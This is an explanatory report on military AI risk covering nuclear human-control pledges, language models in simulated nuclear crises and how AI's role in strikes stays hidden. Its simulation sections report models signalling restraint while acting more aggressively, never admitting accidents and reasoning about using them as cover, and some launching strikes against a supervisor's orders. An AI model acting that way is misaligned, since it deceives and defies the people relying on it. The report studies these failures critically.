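Some of the most useful improvements need no AI. After June 1980, NORAD changed the format of its test messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors, in most conditions, before alerting the bombers. GAO reported in 1985 that false events were still occurring despite these changes.

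### What the pledges of human control cover

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged, in varying terms, to leave the decision on nuclear use to people. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the exceptions are North Korea and Israel. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

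The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This is only a statement of policy, and the ban proposed in the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further.

Accounts of what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026 differ. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, in which Bessent said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear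 launch is surely a major action, but it is unclear what else would count.

China's account was more general. It said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), the same phrase it had used after talks in September (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The two presidents also issued a declaration with President Putin on 19 November, but the text published by China Military does not mention AI.

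Even a pledge that every country kept would leave a gap. Suppose software wrongly classifies a satellite signal as 50 missiles, an officer passes on the assessment, and a general tells the president that an attack is under way. The president has perhaps ten minutes and orders a launch. A human made the decision, so nobody has broken the pledge, but the human had no independent way to know that the attack was not real. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which could shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. (How such models behave in simulated crises is a separate question.)

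The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly anticipated this problem. It promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, which is better than a pledge about the launch alone. But an officer who approves an AI summary without seeing the sensor data arguably satisfies this pledge, just as an officer who approves a Maven target list counts as being in the loop.

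To close the gap, a pledge would have to cover the warning system itself. For example, states could promise that officers will always receive satellite and radar data separately, and that no learned model will process both before the officers see them. Rivals could hardly verify this, since no country would open its warning software to inspection. Each country would still have a reason to comply, because acting on a false alarm could lead to its own destruction.

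In their declaration, the three presidents also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could address the matter. The declaration set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and its last formal meeting with China on nuclear arms control was in November 2023.

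## Do language models recommend escalation in simulated crises?

Early-warning systems help a government judge whether an attack is under way. Language models could influence how the government responds, because staff may ask them to summarise a crisis or list options. If a leader followed a model's advice and ordered a strike, the killing would be deliberate, so it would not count as a serious military AI accident. But advice that repeatedly made force look more sensible than it was could contribute to a crisis spiral.

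When researchers have language models lead or advise countries in simulated crises, the models often escalate, sometimes to using nuclear weapons. But how often they escalate depends heavily on the simulation's rules, so the results are weak evidence about what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having each run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model that had not been trained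 on human ratings of its answers.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when details of the scenario changed.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

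Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation, its own judgement and whether its opponent usually did what it announced. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides chose at the same time, and afterward each could compare the other's signal with its action.

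When little was at stake, Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, its actions were more aggressive than its signals 60–70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

Deadlines made a big difference. Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its open-ended games. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in all of them, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious. In one game with a deadline, it was losing a contest for mineral deposits on the final turn. It reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat, ordered a limited strike, and won.

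The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because those games also used different stories. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The paper says that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike story when no deadline was enforced. That would suggest that the deadline made the difference, but the paper's list of open-ended games doesn't include that story.

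The most widely repeated result is that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, and the paper supports both claims. But a game counts toward the first figure if either side uses a nuclear weapon once, and an average game included about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one strike. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11% of its actions.

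### Accidents that only one side knew about

Once a side took any nuclear step, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace its chosen action with an action one to three steps more severe. This represented miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. The affected side was told that the escalation was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

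In its instructions, the affected model was invited to consider explaining the accident in its next public statement, but no model ever did. Some instead looked for ways to benefit from the accident. Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent didn't know about might provide cover for deliberately deploying nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

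The opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. The comparison seems a bit harsh, because it was often reasonable to assume a move was deliberate. If 10% of a model's nuclear moves are accidents that exceed its signal, and it deliberately exceeds its signal in 60% of the rest, an opponent who assumes that every move exceeding the signal is deliberate will be right about 84% of those moves.

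The silence about accidents is more worrying, because promptly admitting a real accident could keep it from growing into a war. But the rules rewarded silence, since the side that took the more aggressive action each turn gained territory, and an accident therefore often helped the side that caused it. A government whose missile went astray would usually have stronger reasons to explain. Still, the result suggests that a government should not count on a language model to propose admitting a mistake.

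The accidents also distorted the results, because they could only make actions more severe. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and two of those were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the game raised both to an attack on cities. The third time, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike, so the 95% figure may include games in which no model chose to use a nuclear weapon.

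### One question, five answers

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues published in 2026, tests the advice models give on one decision at a time. Experts wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of which are about escalation. In those 76, the model recommends one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

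The share of escalation answers that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model did.

A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The 43% figure sounds less alarming as a rate per answer, since it would mean a model gave its most common answer about 84% of the time if every prompt were alike.

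Inconsistency is a hazard in an adviser even if no single answer is absurd. A staff officer who asks once sees one fluently argued answer and no sign that another run might have produced a different one. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs. If five officers ask it the same question separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets that recommendation. That officer may believe it reflects a careful assessment of the crisis, when it is closer to a random draw. Someone who already wants to make a threat can keep asking until the model recommends one. Inconsistency also makes testing harder, because a single trial would miss the recommendation 80% of the time.

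Human advisers also disagree, and leaders can benefit from hearing them argue. A program could provide something similar by asking a model the same question 20 times and showing how the answers split. Consistency alone is not enough, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often. The experiment may overstate how inconsistent some real systems would be, because it ran the models on a fairly random setting and shuffled the options each time.

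Answers also varied by country. On average, models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real policy, since models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, which describes an earlier, broader foreign policy benchmark, found that all eight models tested recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China. It would therefore be hard to correct for differences by country with a simple rule.

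### The rules or the models?

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers. In the second study, it used nuclear weapons in every deadline game against the other models. In the third, it launched a nuclear attack almost every time.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha on the last move of a board game. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. In one version, Alpha was already winning easily and had no need to launch. GPT-5.2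 and three other models still recommended launching in all 30 English runs of that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. But when Alpha was losing, Opus recommended launching 90% of the time.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the objectives given to the players matter most. The researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times. The players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference from Payne's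 game mattered.

The rules of Payne's game fit their suspicion. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. But a concession would normally have cost territory, which decided who won, so this may not show that the models were unable to back down. Alarming language alone seems to have less effect. In the benchmark, adding language about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations by only about four percentage points.

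In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation, that models learn escalation from what people have written. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less on how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and mostly keep their doubts private. This could well explain why a model makes nuclear threats when told to win. It explains less well why League and Dawson's players avoided war in the first two versions, since they presumably learned from much the same books.

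An experiment that varied the objective and the form of the moves separately could help settle this. League and Dawson estimate that it would take a few hundred runs with a single model, which would cost little compared with most defence research.

### What reduces escalation

Some simple changes make models less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used one small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' 2024 experiment. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack, and ran ten simulations with each change.

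Two of the changes lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. The other three each added fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | n/a |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
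| Think first about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think first about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any changes, there were about six nuclear actions in the ten simulations. When the instructions asked the model to think about de-escalation first, there were none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study tested only one model, chosen as a hard test because it had little safety training. The scores also don't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable without making them better. If a model is slightly more likely to recommend a nuclear threat than talks, a low temperature could make it recommend the threat nearly every time.

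An instruction to think carefully can also increase escalation, even if it doesn't mention force, and whoever wrote it might never find out. In the version of Touchent's game where Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs. When the prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93%. When the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37%. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral consequences or the victims, which the prompt had not.

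Better reasoning may not help either. Fujimoto and Benz describe 2025 experiments with 12 models, including some of OpenAI's early reasoning models, in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

### From a game to a headquarters

It is hard to say whether the models escalate too much, because most of these studies have no human results to compare them with. Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a large and varied group. Some of their scenarios might lead experienced officials to recommend a nuclear threat too, so a rate of 23% isn't necessarily too high. Lamparth and colleagues did include people, but their game had no nuclear options. (Wargames with human players have limits of their own.)

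The multiple-choice format is probably a smaller problem than it seems. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of the escalation prompts with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached. But those conditions can matter a great deal in a crisis, since a threat with a private offer of talks is quite different from a threat alone.

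The benchmark's models are also out of date. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presented the benchmark on 3 December. Almost a month earlier, Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, had tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a successor to the Claude model in the benchmark. In this informal test, models had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, in 21 when they came from a fictional country, and in none when they were American. It struck China in ten of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China.

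Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the other companies' models struck most of the time regardless of nationality. The test is too small to show whether newer models escalate more or less than older ones, but it suggests that a newer model can still treat countries very differently, and that experiments with invented countries would not detect this.

The biggest gap in these studies is that none measured whether people changed their decisions after reading a model's advice. In Payne's game, the models made the decisions, and their choices took effect immediately. Payne told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help to shape what strategists discuss. In the aircraft-recognition experiment, West Point cadets switched to wrong AI advice only about 8% of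 the time, but they could check it against a picture. Strategists have no similar way to check advice about how a rival will react to a threat.

A model can also influence a decision without recommending anything. In the Iran war, Claude's reported role in Maven included summarising documents and answering questions. If a summary describes an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for an attack, a leader may choose force without asking the model what to do. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, identifies a similar problem in wargames where a language model judges the results of ambiguous moves, because players respond to its description as what happened. Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Ordinary benchmarks would not be enough to make that case, and the games can reveal failures but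 cannot show that a system is safe.

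## Would one accident grow into a wider war?

People, not language models, still decide how a country responds to an attack, so whether a weapon's mistake leads to a wider war depends mostly on how leaders react and how much time they have. Most accidents between rival states have ended in protests, apologies or silence. Automated forces might leave leaders too little time to react this way.

### From a sunken ship to a war

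Suppose two navies face each other near a disputed reef. An uncrewed boat mistakes a rival coastguard ship for a missile boat and sinks it, killing 40 people. The rival government has to judge whether the attack was deliberate without being able to see the software error. Its admirals point out that a dozen more of these boats are close to the rest of the fleet, and that waiting could mean losing more ships. The government orders what it considers a limited, defensive strike on the boats. But the first navy has set its defences to return fire automatically. Within minutes several crewed ships are burning, and both governments have to decide how to respond to a real attack.

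The sinking was an accident, since nobody ordered it. The strike on the boats was inadvertent escalation, because the government ordered it but did not expect it to widen the conflict.

A war can escalate inadvertently even when autonomous weapons work as intended. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird of RAND, an American research institute, imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030. To help drive out a Russian invasion, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons to destroy air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it, and use nuclear weapons while it still could. Laird also worries that if one side slows its attacks to invite talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opening may attack harder.

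Any of these steps might not happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival judges the sinking deliberate, a 30% chance that it then uses force, a 30% chance that the first navy strikes back, and a 30% chance that neither government stops there. The chance of war is then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If a crisis raises each of these chances to 70%, the chance of war is 24%, about 30 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same accident could be far more likely to lead to war during a crisis than in a calm period.

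### The flash crash and the flash war

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre compares the danger to a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators found that an automated program had made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and that high-frequency trading programs had then driven the price down further. Other researchers disputed parts of this account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre thinks rival armies' autonomous weapons could also react to each other in ways nobody foresaw, since neither side will show the other its algorithms. In *Foreign Policy* (2018), he wrote that such a "flash war" would be "downright disastrous".

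An exchange of fire grows only if each engagement sets off more than one further engagement on average. If that average, *R*, is 0.5, the exchange dies out after an average of two engagements, including the first, and if *R* is 0.9, it dies out after an average of ten. If *R* is 1.2, the 20th round of replies contains about 38 engagements, and the fighting keeps growing until somebody stops it or runs out of weapons.

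Automation clearly shortens each round. Twenty rounds take a little over three minutes at ten seconds each, but almost three weeks if leaders take a day over each reply. Speed does not by itself raise *R*, and an exchange with an *R* of 0.5 would just end sooner. The danger is that automation removes the time in which a person might decide not to reply.

A small example comes from 2003, soon after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the incident did not escalate because the pilot and the battery were on the same side.

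The 2010 flash crash stopped in a way that a war could not. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds in the E-Mini, a contract that tracks American share prices. Selling pressure eased and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas deaths in a war can't be undone. Scharre points out that war also has no arbiter who can call a time-out.

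Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, but a drone has to fly to its target, and then the army has to bring up another. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes an hour to reach a target 900 km away. Weapons already close together could destroy each other in minutes, which might kill thousands of sailors. But the next wave needs fuel, ammunition and usually an order, so leaders would probably have hours to stop. Cyberattacks don't have this delay, and Scharre told Rodriguez that AI would probably spread fastest there. He expects it will take decades for physical combat to become too fast for humans.

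### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) is built around a wargame in which the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance a dominant China, and all of them had autonomous forces. Players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might simply destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead the fighting killed people, and "It was a different game after that." Because this was a single exploratory game in which somebody had to make up how the machines would behave, it is decent evidence that such escalation is conceivable but poor evidence of how likely it is.

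CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from 2023. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how far the rival had adopted AI, and the other did not. In the first round, the two groups' responses were about equally escalatory on average, and both looked for diplomatic ways out. The uninformed group more often chose mid-level moves to probe the rival (60% of its choices, against 36% for the informed group). In the third round, after the rival had bombed airfields, satellites and early-warning radars, the uninformed group also chose significantly harsher conventional strikes.

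CSIS goes too far in arguing that the first-round result contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the game could not show how players would have treated a rival without it. With only about 15 players in each group, it could also have missed a fairly large difference. The third-round result may matter more, since armies keep their software secret and leaders in a real crisis would usually be in the position of the group that did not know.

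Some wargames have found reasons for restraint. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had 28 people with military experience plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and three had lost a plane with four people on board. None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the others did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three whose crews had died.

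In the wargame, the drone teams joked about their loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a separate survey, 158 military officers favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived. But the wargame had no opposing team, so it tested only the first response to a loss, not whether the two sides would then keep escalating.

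Lin-Greenberg cites a similar contrast from real life. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Milder responses might also encourage more incidents. Another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggested that leaders are more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more wars if fewer soldiers die in them, and say that even small clashes between major powers could grow. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to start a war as losing a crewed plane, replacing crewed planes with drones reduces the risk of war only if it leads to fewer than ten times as many losses.

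The bigger limit for this question is that the drones in Lin-Greenberg's study were the targets. The results give no reason to think a government would be more forgiving of 100 deaths because a machine caused them.

Governments may also automate weapons to frighten a rival. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) asked British MPs and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. Some people read an ambiguous threat, and others read an explicit nuclear threat that either did or did not involve a system that could launch by itself. People found explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent.

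The logic resembles a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving the other to swerve. In the survey, members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but MPs did not. Survey answers are weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave, and Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they do not recommend automated nuclear systems. But a leader who follows the driver's logic has a motive to remove human control in a crisis, when a person who can stop an accident is most useful. Players in RAND's wargame did something similar with conventional forces.

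### What happened in real crises

Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone, worth about $130 million, on 20 June 2019. President Trump said afterward that he had called off air strikes only ten minutes before they were due to begin, because they might have killed 150 people, which was disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says the absence of a crew prevented a wider war, and Trump said much the same.

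Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia. Within two weeks, American forces had bombed the militia and killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. The contractor's death led to far more violence than the loss of the drone had, although the two governments then stopped escalating.

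Leaders have also contained a fatal shootdown during a nuclear crisis. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Days earlier, President Kennedy and his advisers had planned to answer such an attack by destroying the missile site responsible. Kennedy set the plan aside and waited, though he said the United States should bomb the sites if they fired on more planes. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles. An automated system following the original plan would have attacked the site immediately.

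The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to a spiral. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India bombed nine sites on 7 May, and Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian jets. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones at each other, and India counted 300 to 400 in a single night. On 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases and Pakistan fired missiles at Indian ones. Senior officers from the two countries agreed to a ceasefire in a call that afternoon.

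The conflict grew for four days, but governments seem to have chosen each of the main steps, and there is no public evidence that automated systems triggered each other. The drones may have both restrained and prolonged the fighting. They let each side retaliate without risking pilots, an example of what Lin-Greenberg, quoted by Space Daily, calls "new rungs on the escalation ladder". But they also kept attacks going on nights when the fighting might otherwise have paused.

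The same two countries had a clearer case of an accident on 9 March 2022, when India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake. It crashed in Pakistan near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry but did not fire back. If the missile had hit a Pakistani air base on the night of 9 May 2025, Pakistan would have had little reason to think it was a mistake.

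### Which accident would be the exception?

Most accidents don't escalate, because leaders usually expect to lose more from a war than from letting one incident pass. An isolated incident is also fairly easy to recognise as an accident, since a government starting a war would be unlikely to fire just one missile. Petrov doubted his warning for a similar reason: he thought a real nuclear attack would involve more than five missiles. Even a government that thinks an attack was deliberate may back down. Many Iranian leaders believed that the United States had shot down Flight 655 on purpose, but Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown.

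AI could make accidents harder to recognise because many weapons could malfunction at once. If 30 crews fire in the same minute, somebody has almost certainly given an order, but 30 drones might do it because of one faulty update. This would look to a rival like a coordinated attack, and its knowledge of earlier, more isolated accidents would wrongly suggest that the firing was deliberate.

An accident is most likely to widen a conflict if it happens during a crisis and kills many people or damages something that a country's nuclear forces rely on. The risk is higher still if leaders think they will lose their remaining weapons by waiting. These conditions tend to occur together because armed forces mostly move weapons close to a rival and switch on automatic modes when they expect trouble. Minab is not a useful test because the war had already begun that morning. The historical record is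 fairly reassuring, but very little of it involves rivals operating large autonomous forces near each other.

### Hotlines, rules and pauses

A hotline helps only if the other side has a reason to believe what it hears. Scharre points out that the Soviet Union could have called Washington in 1983 to ask about the five missiles, but the Americans would have denied launching them whether or not they had. After an accident with conventional weapons, a government can support its explanation by doing things a real attacker would be unlikely to do. It can ground every weapon of that type, or give the positions of those still in the air so that the other side can shoot them down.

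A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, the EP-3 had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan, and American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Both incidents still ended peacefully, so a working hotline may not be essential when the two sides are otherwise calm. Other signals are not a dependable substitute, since a full understanding of deterrent signalling between the United States and China is still elusive, according to NDU Press (2023).

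In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help in a case like the 30 drones if it covers military systems and reaches commanders within minutes. Written notices between diplomats would be too slow. To act in time, a government would also have to admit that its weapons had failed before it knew why. India took two days to admit its failure publicly, and in Payne's simulated crises no language model admitted an accident.

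Rivals could also agree on how autonomous craft should behave near each other. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, argues that the existing rules fit uncrewed craft badly because some require precautions such as a constant lookout and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a wargame in which experts tested new rules in a future South China Sea crisis. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refuses.

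Shugart thinks the United States would give up little by publishing such a rule, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. That is also a reason to expect only a modest benefit. Still, a published rule could help China tell a malfunction from an order. If American boats normally stay at least 500 metres from Chinese ships, one that comes closer has probably malfunctioned. However, an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it, for example by sending fishing boats to push the American craft out of an area.

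The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests borrowing the idea of circuit breakers, which pause trading, from the stock market. No central authority can impose a pause on a war, but a military could build one into its own weapons. For example, if its boats fired more than five times in a minute, they could all stop attacking new targets until an officer approved, while still shooting down incoming missiles. This would lower *R*, even if only one side did it. But an enemy might trigger the pause with decoys just before a real attack, so commanders would be tempted to switch it off in a crisis.

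## Why might AI's part in a military accident stay hidden?

Outsiders usually cannot check a government's claim that faulty software caused an accident. They can often establish that a missile hit a building, and whose missile it was. But to find out what a targeting program displayed beforehand, they need records that only the armed forces hold, if anyone kept them.

### Secret records and missing ones

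Barakat survived the 2019 attack on a vehicle that Maven had detected near Barisha, Syria, and told his story to the American radio network NPR about five weeks later. Shabibi points out that Maven's part became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. For more than six years, anyone who investigated the attack had no reason to ask whether software had played a part.

The Pentagon opened a second review of the attack after NPR investigated, but never released the results. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so outsiders can't tell how many similar cases there are. It is still unclear whether Maven only marked a moving vehicle or labelled it as a threat, which greatly affects how much of the blame belongs to the software.

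AI's part in an accident is harder to uncover if nobody recorded it than if the record is classified, because a classified record may eventually leak. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven had helped to identify the targets. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), when reporters asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

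AI's part in a strike can stay hidden if nobody looks for it. Airwars has read hundreds of American reviews of civilian deaths and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. A review that doesn't mention AI is therefore very weak evidence that AI played no part. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI contributed to a strike. If reviewers would notice its part 90% of the time, a review that doesn't mention AI lowers that chance to 9%. If they would notice only 5% of the time, it lowers the chance to 49%.

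Part of this gap should be easy to close. The US agency that took over Maven's image recognition already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. If the military kept those labels in its strike files, investigators would at least know which cases to look at.

### A drone that looks the same either way

A weapon can also destroy the evidence of AI's role when it explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that remotely piloted aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter, had hunted down forces retreating from Tripoli in 2020. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". Newspapers reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time.

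The panel's wording leaves this open. The "or" means piloted aircraft could have made the attacks, and the remark about programming describes what the drones could do without a data link, without establishing that they attacked anyone that way.

*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints an article from The Verge in which two experts read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine-learning software was used to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work autonomously, but that nobody knew whether it had. He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a drone.
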